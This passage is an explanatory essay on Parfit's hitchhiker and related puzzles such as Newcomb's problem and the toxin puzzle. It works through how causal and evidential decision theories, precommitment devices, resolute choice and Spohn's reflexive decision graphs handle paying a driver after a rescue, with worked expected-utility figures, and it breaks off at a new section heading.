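# Parfit's hitchhiker in causal decision theories that model the agent's own past

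## What is Parfit's hitchhiker, and why do the standard theories refuse to pay?

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A person stranded in a desert will get a ride to safety only if the driver expects payment afterwards. Once in town, the passenger already has the ride, so paying is a pure loss. But if drivers are good at identifying people who would refuse to pay, those people tend to stay in the desert. Academian and Heighn's wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes the problem as one of making a sacrifice after receiving the benefit it secures.

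The case is named after the British philosopher Derek Parfit and is a problem for the two leading decision theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an option by what choosing it would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an option by how good the news of choosing it would be. The two give different answers to other puzzles involving prediction, but here both imply that the passenger should keep the money. The causal reason seems simple, since paying now can't cause a ride that is already over. But how firm that verdict is depends on what exactly the passenger is choosing, because a causal account of the case might also include an earlier decision, commitment or policy that the driver could read.

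### Parfit's own case

In the story Parfit (1984) told in *Reasons and Persons*, the narrator's car breaks down as he drives through a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a ride home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay on arrival. But he is transparent, meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying at home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break the promise, and the stranger can tell. He spends the night in the desert. Nobody's life is at stake in this version, but a trustworthy man, disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him, would have got home.

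Parfit was examining the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that their own life go as well as possible. He calls a theory indirectly individually self-defeating when a person who tries to achieve the aims it sets will, on the whole, achieve them less well. Parfit sets aside cases where this happens through mere incompetence, such as a thief who keeps misjudging the risk of capture, because the fault is the thief's. The man in the desert makes no such mistake. None of his acts is worse for him than another he could have chosen, yet he fares worse than a trustworthy man would because of the kind of person he is. Parfit also gives the example of Kate, a writer whose passion for her books drives her to exhaustion and depression, though with a weaker passion she would find her work boring. Her overwork is clearly bad for her only if happiness is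 what makes a life go well, an assumption the desert case does not need.

Parfit did not take this as a reason to reject the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, each person's aim is a good life, and this aim does not require being never self-denying when that would make life worse. Someone who believes the theory and could become trustworthy would have most reason to do so. Spending the night in the desert therefore does not result from following the theory's advice, and in Parfit's terms the theory does not fail by its own standards.

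It implies, strangely, that a person may have good reason to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Parfit accepts this and defends it with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is not. So it can be rational to acquire a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, even though acts done from that motive are irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. By the same reasoning, the man in the desert should become someone who pays, although each payment would still be irrational by the standards of self-interest. Many later writers reject this last claim.

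The argument relies heavily on transparency. Parfit points out that people who can deceive others may do best to seem trustworthy while remaining never self-denying, keeping promises in public and breaking some in secret. He rules out this strategy by assuming perfect transparency, and remarks that cheap and accurate lie detectors might make the assumption more widely true.

### The driver who reads faces

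Later discussions mostly use a harsher story. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the hitchhiker is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is very good at reading facial expressions. Both are perfectly selfish, and the ride costs $100, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in town. The hitchhiker agrees to pay, but the driver sees that this is a lie and drives off. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) raised the fare to $1,000, gave the driver 99% accuracy in detecting lies, and valued death as a loss of $1,000,000. Their driver cannot enforce payment.

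In Parfit's original version, the hitchhiker's face reveals when they are lying. In newer versions, the driver is unusually good at reading people, and the degree of skill can vary. The driver needs to know whether the hitchhiker will pay. A blush, a belief or a present intention is useful only as evidence of that, because a hitchhiker who sincerely intends to pay is still a bad risk if they will change their mind at the cash machine.

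Let survival be worth 1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and death 0, and let paying cost 1,000. The driver has probability r of correctly reading what the hitchhiker would do in town, whether that is to pay or to refuse. The driver offers a ride if and only if the reading is that the hitchhiker will pay. The hitchhiker cares only about survival and money. Guilt, gratitude and reputation play no part, the two will never meet again, and the hitchhiker cannot make a binding commitment in the desert.

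| | Driver expects payment and gives the ride | Driver expects refusal and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker would pay in town | 999,000 | 0 |
| Hitchhiker would refuse in town | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If we take the driver's decision as given and compare the rows within one column, paying is never better. It is 1,000 worse in the first column and equal to not paying in the second. But the hitchhiker's row also makes one column far more likely than the other. The difficulty is whether that fact should count once the hitchhiker is in town, and stating this precisely requires distinguishing what an act causes from what merely goes along with it.

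### Causal graphs, conditioning and intervention

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to effects. Five variables are enough here. *Disposition* is what the hitchhiker is inclined to do on reaching town, *Reading* is the driver's judgement of it, and *Ride* is whether the driver takes the hitchhiker along. *Pay*, the act node, is the physical act of paying or refusing in town. *Value* is the final payoff. The arrows are:

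- Disposition → Reading → Ride → Value
- Disposition → Pay → Value
- Ride → Pay

The last arrow is there because only someone who reaches town can pay. No arrow runs from Pay back to Reading or Ride, because both happen before the payment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes, because an added variable may carry the influence of one node to another. The single node Disposition is therefore a simplification. A theorist could replace it with an earlier decision or a policy, which would produce a different graph with more places to intervene.

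Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, states two conditions that graphs of this kind must meet to account for correlations. If two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause. And once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects carry further information about it. In the hitchhiker's graph, Disposition is the common cause of the driver's reading and the later payment, so the driver can correctly predict the payment without backward causation.

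Conditioning means revising probabilities on learning a fact. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of both together divided by the probability of B. Suppose that an onlooker thinks the hitchhiker equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, and that r is 0.99. The onlooker then sees the hitchhiker arrive in town in the driver's car. The probability that this is a payer rises to

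P(payer | ride) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

The onlooker has reasoned against the direction of the arrows, from an effect to its cause.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. It cuts the arrows into that variable and changes only what lies downstream. If a police officer orders the driver to take the hitchhiker, whatever the driver thinks of the promise, that is the intervention do(Ride = yes). The hitchhiker survives, so Value changes, but the probability that the hitchhiker is a payer stays at 0.5 because the onlooker has learned nothing about the hitchhiker's character. The ride would have been evidence about that character if the driver had decided to give it after judging the promise.

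### The two formulas

Both theories rank acts by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Write a for an act, x for what the agent has observed so far, o for an outcome and U for utility. The formulas, adapted from those of Yudkowsky and Soares, are:

- EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | Act = a, x) · U(o)
- CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(Act = a), x) · U(o)

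The sum runs over all outcomes. Under EDT, the agent treats the act as evidence and updates its beliefs about anything connected with the act, including its causes. Under CDT, the agent treats the act as an intervention, so only the act's effects can vary. In both formulas, the agent conditions on the observation x before comparing acts.

CDT can also be formulated without graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several other formulations, which make equivalent recommendations whenever a case meets their background assumptions. One, by the philosopher David Lewis, uses dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the agent's present acts. The expected utility of an act A is Σ P(K) · U(K & A), where K ranges over these hypotheses. Once the hitchhiker is in town, every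 hypothesis still worth considering places the ride in the past, where no present act can affect it.

### Why the passenger keeps the money

Apply the formulas in town, where the observation x is that the driver has given the ride. The causal reasoner intervenes on Pay. This cuts the arrows from Disposition and Ride and leaves everything upstream as it was, so the ride is certain whichever act the reasoner considers:

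- paying: 999,000
- refusing: 1,000,000

Refusing comes out 1,000 ahead. The driver's accuracy drops out of the calculation, so the result would be the same even if the driver were never wrong. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) reaches the same result with a smaller graph that has two nodes, Driver and Pay. It allows for an arrow from Driver to Pay because the passenger sees what the driver predicted. Intervening on Pay removes that arrow too, so the only effect of paying is to lose $1,000.

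One might expect more from EDT. Paying is, after all, an excellent sign of being the sort of person whom drivers rescue. But the passenger in town has no use for signs of a rescue. Its probability, given what the passenger has observed, is already 1, and further evidence cannot raise it. What remains is the news that the passenger is 1,000 poorer, which is bad news. So the evidential reasoner also compares 999,000 with 1,000,000 and refuses. (The formula needs both acts to have some positive probability, because nobody can condition on something they are certain will not happen.)

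Causal and evidential reasoners both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A causal reasoner would ignore the link between payment and rescue even without knowing what the driver had decided. An evidential reasoner ignores it only because they already know the driver's decision, and would give it a lot of weight if they were still unsure.

### What the hitchhiker foresees

A hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT, and knows it, can work out while still in the desert that they will refuse to pay at the cash machine. Saying "I'll pay" has no downside, so either theory would recommend saying it if it could help. It hardly does, because the driver judges the hitchhiker rather than the words. With r at 0.99, a hitchhiker who would refuse gets left behind 99 times in 100.

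Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide, there and then, to pay, even though that decision would secure the ride. His narrator knows that paying will be worse for him when the time comes, and that he never does what is worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do," Parfit writes. The narrator could decide to pay only if he believed that he would sometimes do what is worse for him.

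If the driver detects only lies, a hitchhiker who sincerely but falsely believes that he will pay gets the ride and then keeps his money. Parfit rules this out by stipulating that the hitchhiker would not have the belief unless it was true. When r measures how accurately the driver predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay, self-deception offers no such advantage.

Parfit's reply depends on the narrator's certainty about his own character. It does not show that decisions made in the desert are always ineffective, and a hitchhiker who had some way to penalize or prevent refusal would be in a different position. In the case as stated, the hitchhiker has no such means. He will choose freely in town, and he has a good idea of what he will choose.

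### How much better payers do

The cost of being a refuser is easy to calculate. A person disposed to pay gets the ride when the driver reads them correctly, and then ends up with 999,000. A person disposed to refuse gets the ride only when the driver makes a mistake, and then ends up with 1,000,000. Before the driver has made up their mind, the expectations are therefore:

- payers: r × 999,000
- refusers: (1 − r) × 1,000,000

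At r = 0.99, payers expect 989,010 and refusers expect 10,000. The two expectations are equal when r × 999,000 = (1 − r) × 1,000,000, which gives r = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. Payers expect more whenever the driver's accuracy is above that threshold, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At an accuracy of 0.6, which a moderately perceptive stranger might manage, payers expect 599,400 and refusers 400,000.

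The threshold is low because the fare is small compared with the value of survival. If survival is worth V and the fare is c, the break-even accuracy is V / (2V − c). A fare of 500,000 would raise it to two thirds. As the fare approaches the full value of survival, the break-even accuracy approaches 1, since paying that much would leave the payer with almost nothing.

These figures compare kinds of people before the driver decides, whereas the formulas in the section before last compare acts after the decision. Both sets of numbers are correct. Among the people who reach town, refusers do better by exactly 1,000 each, but very few refusers get there. Causal decision theorists can accept every figure here and still deny that doing better on average makes paying the rational act. This dispute began with an older puzzle.

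### Newcomb's problem, with closed boxes and with open ones

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagined a being with an extraordinary record of predicting people's choices. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The being has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

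Under CDT the agent takes both boxes, because intervening on the act does not change the probability that the opaque box is full, and taking both yields $1,000 more whether it is full or empty. Under EDT the choice is evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

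The hitchhiker's situation has much of this structure. Somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. A large benefit depended on that act, the agent can now take a small one, and the agent's present choice has no effect on the prediction. But the passenger in town already knows how the driver decided, whereas Nozick's agent has to choose without knowing whether the million is there.

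The transparent Newcomb problem removes that difference. Both boxes are see-through, so the agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing. ("Transparent" here describes the boxes, whereas Parfit used it of a person.) Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher. In their version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. According to Yudkowsky's post, Drescher's own rule was apparently stricter, and the agent had to be someone who would leave the $1,000 behind whether the second box looked full or empty. The looser rule matches the hitchhiker better, because the driver considers only what the hitchhiker would do after a rescue.

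Yudkowsky and Soares call Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem precisely equivalent. In the Newcomb problem, an agent who sees a full box gets 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,001,000 for taking both, and an agent who sees an empty box can still get 1,000. Subtracting 1,000 from each figure gives the hitchhiker's payoffs of 999,000, 1,000,000 and 0. This match depends on the agent who sees an empty box choosing to take the 1,000, whereas the hitchhiker whom the driver leaves behind has no choice to make.

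| | Does the agent know the result of the prediction? | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| Transparent Newcomb problem, box full | Yes | takes both boxes | takes both boxes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Yes | refuses | refuses |

Although the two problems have a similar structure, many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay, while the most common view of the transparent boxes is that a rational agent takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing causes this difference. They point out that death in the desert is vivid in one story and the untouched $1,000 in the other, and that cheating a rescuer is a moral wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor is not. They conclude that the agent should give up the $1,000 in both cases, as their functional decision theory recommends. But the framing could equally be misleading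 people about the hitchhiker, since it is hard to keep in mind that this passenger feels no gratitude and will never see the driver again. Moving from CDT to EDT does not settle the matter, because an evidential reasoner gets a million dollars in Nozick's version, where the box is closed, but still has no reason to pay the driver.

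## Does a commitment made in the desert solve the problem for a causal reasoner?

A causal reasoner in the desert can foresee refusing to pay in town, and knows that the driver is likely to predict this and leave them behind. The obvious remedy is to commit to paying before the driver decides, but whether this works depends on what committing involves. The reasoner could sign a contract that makes refusal expensive, set up a device that makes refusal impossible, or simply decide to pay. The contract and the device are binding commitments, meaning earlier steps that remove or penalize a later option. The calculations below relax the earlier assumption that the hitchhiker has access to neither.

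### A contract, a device and an intention

Suppose the hitchhiker can sign a contract in the desert under which a court will fine them 1,500 if they reach town and refuse to pay. This adds a node, Contract, to the causal graph, with arrows to Value and Disposition. The arrow to Value is there because the fine lowers the value of refusing from 1,000,000 to 998,500. The arrow to Disposition is there because a causal reasoner who faces the fine is inclined to pay. In town, they compare 999,000 for paying with 998,500 for refusing, and they pay without having changed how they reason. Any fine above 1,000 would have the same effect, and the court never has to collect it. Mele's *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* describes a harsher contract, under which a person who fails to follow through must give their most prized possessions to their worst enemy.

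Some people can create a penalty without a court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who hates breaking promises and can therefore change their own incentives just by promising something to a friend. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) discusses "private side bets", which give an agent an extra reason to keep a resolution without involving anyone else. Saying "I'll pay" changes the payoffs for people like these, but not for this hitchhiker, who cares only about survival and money.

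A device works differently because it leaves the hitchhiker nothing to decide in town. Suppose the hitchhiker can instruct a bank to transfer the fare on arrival, with no way to cancel. The new node, Device, has arrows to Reading and Pay, and the arrow from Disposition to Pay disappears because the hitchhiker's inclinations no longer affect whether the fare is paid. The classic example is Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them.

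The contract is more flexible than the bank transfer. If the passenger arrives and discovers an urgent need for the 1,000, they can keep it and pay the fine, whereas the bank will transfer the money regardless.

An intention changes neither the payoffs nor the options. If the passenger chooses afresh in town using the CDT formula, they intervene on Pay, and refusing is still 1,000 better. The earlier intention doesn't affect the act. It therefore doesn't affect a driver who predicts the act accurately, so the node Intention has no arrow to Pay or Reading.

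| Step taken in the desert | Arrows from the new node | Value of paying in town | Value of refusing in town | What a causal reasoner does in town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a fine of 1,500 | to Disposition and Value | 999,000 | 998,500 | pays |
| Device that transfers the fare | to Reading and Pay | 999,000 | not available | has no choice to make |
| Intention to pay | none, if the agent chooses afresh | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | refuses |

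### How much a causal reasoner would pay for a device

Setting up the device in the desert is an act, and CDT evaluates it like any other. Because Device is upstream of Reading, the intervention do(Device = yes) changes the probability of a ride. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, the device raises the hitchhiker's expected payoff from a refuser's 10,000 to a payer's 989,010. A causal reasoner would therefore pay up to 979,010 for the device, in the same units as the fare. This assumes that the device's price is due whether or not the driver gives the ride. If it were due only in town, and the device enforced that payment too, the limit would rise to about 988,899, because a hitchhiker whom the driver misread and left behind would owe nothing.

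More generally, if survival is worth V, the fare is c and the driver's accuracy is r, the device is worth at most (2r − 1)V − rc. This maximum is 199,400 at an accuracy of 0.6 and falls to zero at the break-even accuracy of about 0.50025. A causal reasoner facing Newcomb's problem would also want to bind themselves before the prediction. At 99% accuracy, a device that forced them to take one box would be worth up to 979,000.

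Once the driver has given the ride, setting up the device can no longer affect Reading and would only make the passenger pay the fare. A causal reasoner who would have given almost everything for the device in the desert would therefore refuse it in the car, even if it were free.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

A price of several hundred thousand seems wasteful when the hitchhiker could just pay the fare. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) argues that rational agents can avoid this kind of waste. He distinguishes three kinds of chooser. A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and ignores what they will later want to do, so a myopic hitchhiker plans to pay and then changes their mind at the cash machine. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and adopts only a plan that they will want to carry out. A sophisticated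 hitchhiker foresees that they would refuse to pay, so they rule out "get the ride and then pay" and look for a binding device. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and, as long as events turn out as expected, carries it out because it was the best plan, so a resolute hitchhiker pays.

An agent who applies CDT at each choice, and knows that they will go on doing so, is a sophisticated chooser.

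McClennen illustrates the cost with a game between two players, A and B. If A proposes cooperation and B agrees, A must then decide whether to do her part. If she does, each gets 4. If she backs out, she gets 5 and B gets 1. B can avoid this risk by not cooperating, in which case each gets 2. A can also start by paying a third party to guarantee her part, and then each gets 3. A is in much the same position as the hitchhiker, and B as the driver. A sophisticated A knows that she would back out and that B knows this, so she pays for the guarantee. Each ends up with 3, although both would have preferred 4. Similarly, a hitchhiker who buys the device at price k expects 989,010 − k, whereas one whom the driver can count on to pay anyway expects the full 989,010.

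Sophisticated choice relies on a principle McClennen calls separability, which says that an agent at a later stage of a plan should choose exactly as they would if they faced the remaining options with no history. In town, the remaining options are to keep 1,000 or give it to someone who can do nothing in return. A selfish person who faced that choice with no history would keep the money, so separability requires the passenger to keep it too.

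McClennen rejects the principle by appealing to results. Decision theorists usually criticise myopic choosers because sophisticated choosers do better. Resolute choosers do better still, since they don't spend resources on precommitment devices and remain free to respond to new information. Only their own way of choosing keeps sophisticated agents from the better outcome, so McClennen concludes that they have a reason to change it. He doesn't claim that resoluteness is always rational, and he accepts that the case for it is weaker for agents who doubt their own capacity to choose rationally.

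Becoming resolute is less like giving up myopic choice than it seems, because only the resolute person has to do something that they expect, at the time, to be worse for them. McClennen gives the hitchhiker an excellent reason to become resolute while the driver is still deciding, but a causal reasoner in town can accept this and still ask what the payment will achieve.

Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, defends the causal side of this dispute. He argues that agents directly control only their present choice and should treat their future acts like the acts of somebody else. He applies this to an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which an agent makes two choices in a row:

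- The agent takes one box or two. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take one box.
- The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, the agent takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, and probably gets $125. Taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would have brought $50 more, whatever the predictor had done. Schwarz accepts this because the agent never controls both choices at once, so the better combination was never available, just as one player in a game can't choose the other player's move. If he is right, the hitchhiker can correctly judge in the desert that the best plan includes paying, and still rationally refuse in town.

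### Does having intended to pay give the passenger a reason to pay?

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks that a commitment can solve the problem. He considers a farmer who needs a neighbour's help with the harvest and offers to help in return. Once the neighbour has helped, returning the favour brings the farmer no further benefit. The farmer does best by giving a sincere assurance, but nobody can sincerely promise to do something while expecting to have better reason not to do it. People sometimes break promises they made sincerely, but nobody can plan to do this, because someone who planned to break a promise would not be making it sincerely. The best course of action that the farmer can choose therefore includes returning the help.

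An opponent might say that the reason to keep the promise is stronger when the farmer makes it, and the reason to break it is stronger later. Gauthier replies that a farmer who foresaw this change could not make the promise sincerely. He therefore proposes a different standard of rationality. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

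For promises, this becomes a fairly precise test. When the time comes to act, the agent should keep a promise if they expect keeping it to leave them better off than if they had made no promise at all. A passenger who pays ends up with 999,000. Without the promise they would probably have died in the desert, so they should pay, even if they have since realised that the driver would have accepted 500. Gauthier argues that people who went back on any offer they came to think too generous would find nobody willing to deal with them. But suppose the passenger learns in town that a search party was minutes away and would have taken them home for free. Making no promise would then have left them with 1,000,000, so under Gauthier's test they may keep the money.

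Gauthier also compares making up one's mind with using a device. In the toxin puzzle, a person gets a million dollars for intending to drink something that will make them ill for a day. Gauthier imagines them spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the person offering the money, it would be rational despite the unpleasant night. He concludes that it must be rational simply to decide to drink the toxin, which brings the same money without the night on the couch. His opponent can agree that deciding is worthwhile, if it is possible, and still deny that drinking the toxin is rational. Unlike the strapped person, someone who has only decided to drink it has to choose again in the morning.

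Gauthier's test compares the passenger's situation with a different past, in which they made no promise. Under CDT, that comparison is irrelevant in town, because the passenger has already had the ride whether they pay or refuse. An agent who follows the test is therefore not evaluating the payment by its effects, even if they adopted the test because of the test's effects. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, similarly objects that Gauthier shows at most that being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating agreements. It may not benefit them when the time comes to keep one.

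Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives intentions a more modest role. People make plans because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. He says that intentions provide "framework reasons", which help determine what options are worth considering. These reasons have force because planning helps agents satisfy their rational desires. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped on reflection, if reconsidering would have taken more time and effort than it was worth. But reconsidering at the cash machine takes a few seconds and saves 1,000, so this argument does little to support paying.

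A habit of not reconsidering plans might do more. Bratman thinks that people usually stick to plans without deliberating about whether to reconsider them, and he judges the habits behind this by their long-term effects. If such a habit stops the passenger from reopening the question, the graph has an arrow from Intention to Pay after all, and the driver can take it into account. The passenger then pays because they never do the causal calculation, which would still favour refusing. Bratman limits how far good habits can justify individual acts, to avoid defending people who follow a useful rule even when they can see that breaking it would be better. He suspects that McClennen's less restricted view may be better suited to designing artificial planning systems than to judging human beings.

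In later work Bratman rejects both sophisticated and resolute choice. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, he thinks resolute choosers are too rigid when their evaluations change, while a theory of sophisticated choice can't explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan they no longer prefer. He instead asks whether the agent will regret abandoning the plan. This works well for someone who wants to save for retirement but would rather spend each month's contribution, because they will eventually regret having saved nothing. It doesn't help the driver, because a passenger who refuses to pay ends up with both the ride and the extra 1,000 and has nothing to regret. The hitchhiker's problem is more like the toxin puzzle than a case of temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that a rational person would stop in time in one well-known case of gradual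 temptation, but no such agreement that it is rational to drink the toxin.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) surveys this dispute and begins with a dilemma: committing to an option seems redundant if the agent already prefers it and irrational if they don't. Andreou argues that some benefits of cooperation and self-control are available only to agents who can commit to an option they disprefer. If rational agents can be resolute, paying for a binding device may be unnecessary, and useful mainly to people who are irrationally irresolute. Andreou also suggests that verdicts on acts and on ways of deliberating seem to conflict only because people evaluate the two differently. The conflict disappears if we judge both over the whole course of events, or both moment by moment. In the hitchhiker's case, judging the whole course favours getting the ride and paying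 for it. Judging moment by moment favours refusing to pay in town, and a causal reasoner has to judge this way because the formula compares only the acts still available.

### Is "CDT with precommitment" enough?

Some people conclude that CDT needs no replacement, because a causal reasoner who can precommit will do so in the desert and will then do as well as anyone else, apart from the price of the device. This is correct where a contract or device is available in time, since standard CDT already recommends using it.

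But the original story includes no such opportunity, and even a hitchhiker who had one might not think to use it until after the driver had judged them. Andreou makes the more general point that suitable devices can be hard to identify or obtain. A hitchhiker without a device still faces the original problem, even if they clearly see that they would have bought one.

The proposal is a stronger claim if "precommitment" includes resolutions that nothing enforces. Suppose the passenger could refuse without penalty and pays only because they resolved to. They have then chosen an outcome worth 999,000 over one worth 1,000,000. If they accept the causal calculation and pay anyway, they are following an additional rule about keeping resolutions, and that rule, rather than CDT, explains the payment.

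A defender could reply that CDT itself recommends adopting this rule. In the desert, becoming someone who keeps resolutions would make the driver more likely to predict payment, so the hitchhiker has good reason to try even if success is unlikely. If a resolution has probability q of holding in town, and the driver predicts the final act with 99% accuracy, then resolving to pay is worth q × 979,010 more than doing nothing. A resolution that would hold only one time in ten is still worth 97,901. But to the extent that the hitchhiker succeeds, they have either removed the later choice in town, as a device would, or stopped deciding by causal effects alone.

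A still broader version of the rule tells agents to do whatever they would have wanted to precommit to, even if they never had the chance. A causal reasoner has no reason to adopt this version in full, because binding oneself can influence later predictions but not earlier ones. This limit matters in cases such as retro blackmail, where causal agents do badly even if they can bind themselves. It also matters to a passenger who first hears of the rule in town, since they would lose 1,000 by adopting it then and gain nothing.

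## What if the decision to pay was already made before the ride?

An unenforced intention doesn't help a hitchhiker who decides afresh in town. But people often decide something well in advance and later just do it. If the hitchhiker decides in the desert, the decision comes before the driver's reading and could cause both the reading and the later payment. A causal theory might then recommend paying without any contract or device.

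The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a theory of this kind after changing his mind about Newcomb's problem. From 1976 he argued for taking both boxes, and he accepted the usual explanation that people who do so end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he calls that explanation self-pitying and argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. A repeated version of the problem, which he discusses in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), had added to his doubts. Suppose an agent faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days. On the last day a standard causal reasoner takes both boxes, and a competent predictor expects this. Since nothing the agent does on day 99 can change that, the same reasoning applies to day 99, and so on back to the first day. The agent collects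 $100,000 in total, whereas a reliable one-boxer would have collected $100 million.

### Acts and the decisions behind them

Spohn begins with what he calls a decision graph, which an agent uses when choosing. It contains act nodes for what the agent can do and occurrence nodes for everything else that matters. No arrows lead into the act nodes, because the agent treats the acts as open. The agent also doesn't need probabilities for their own acts, since they will choose the best act however likely they thought it was beforehand.

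The decision itself does not appear in such a graph, because the agent is using the graph to reach it. Spohn thinks that theorists overlook this because they often call act nodes "decision nodes". He adds the missing variable and calls the result a reflexive decision graph. His decision nodes stand for the whole state of mind that causes an act, including the agent's beliefs, their desires and the intention these lead to. An act node's only parent is its decision node, but a decision node can have effects besides the act.

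Spohn writes that his "entire argument stands and falls with" the possibility of these side effects. They are common. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn observes that the natural world responds to our states of mind almost entirely through our acts, whereas other people also learn about them from our speech, gestures and faces, and from emotions we cannot hide. Parfit's narrator spends the night in the desert because his blushes, a side effect of this kind, give him away.

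### The toxin puzzle, decided late or early

Spohn develops the theory with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka invented and Gauthier also used. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes an illness that lasts only a few hours. A "cerebroscope" reads the person's intentions to determine whether they get the money. By noon they have nothing to gain from drinking, and someone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

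The ordinary decision graph has one arrow from *Drink* to *Illness* and another from *Scan* to *Reward*. Nothing connects Drink with Scan, so not drinking is better. Spohn adds a decision node in two different places:

- **Late decision, at noon:** Decision → Drink → Illness, and separately Scan → Reward
- **Early decision, before midnight:** Decision → Drink → Illness, and Decision → Scan → Reward

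A person who decides at noon can no longer affect the scan, so they should decide not to drink. If they decide before midnight instead, they are choosing between getting both $10,000 and a few hours of illness, or getting neither. They prefer to get both, so they decide to drink, and the next day they do. In the graph for the early decision, every arrow runs forwards in time. Spohn argues that this is the right graph for the puzzle, because the scientist asked for a decision by midnight and a person who waits until noon has not made one by then.

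An observer might well see the person decide early to drink and then decide again at noon. Spohn gives the example of a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later, with good reason, no longer wants to. But people can't include such a reversal in their own plans, because someone who expects to decide the matter again has not yet decided it. For Spohn, being decided also includes intending not to reconsider. A reflexive graph represents the agent's point of view, so it has only one decision node for each act.

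Spohn calls the ability to stick to a decision "commitment power". He estimates that resisting the Sirens would take a superhuman amount of it, drinking the toxin would take some courage, and taking one box would take very little commitment power. He thinks McClennen's resolute and sophisticated choosers follow the same decision rule but decide at different times.

### Newcomb's problem and the unknown cause

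A predictor who is right 95% of the time makes predictions that are strongly correlated with people's acts. Since neither the prediction nor the act causes the other, they must have a common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells, who introduced graphs that include the agent's own decision in 1982, left this cause unspecified. Call it X. It might be a gene or something in the agent's upbringing. The arrows in his graph are:

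- X → Prediction → Money
- X → Decision → Take → Money

X can influence the agent's choice only through their state of mind, which they know when they choose. Given that knowledge, the act provides no further evidence about X, and so none about the prediction. The agent should therefore take both boxes. Eells reached this conclusion within EDT, which people usually associate with taking one box.

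Spohn's graph has no X, because the decision itself is the common cause:

- Decision → Prediction → Money
- Decision → Take → Money

With a 95% accurate predictor, deciding to take one box now has an expected value of $950,000, and deciding to take both has an expected value of $51,000. A causal reasoner who accepts this graph should take one box.

Which choice is rational therefore depends on which graph is correct, and the story leaves that open. Spohn argues for his own graph from what agents believe about themselves. Agents who think they are rational expect to maximise expected utility when they act. They should find it hard to believe that a predictor could do so well by looking at something irrelevant, such as the shape of their nose. More plausibly, the predictor has the same theory of them as they have of themselves, and is responding to how they decide. Spohn doesn't claim that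 everyone must accept this, and he allows that Eells's graph may be correct. He concludes that one-boxing is rational for an agent who is confident enough that their decision influences the prediction.

### Smoking genes and dangerous desires

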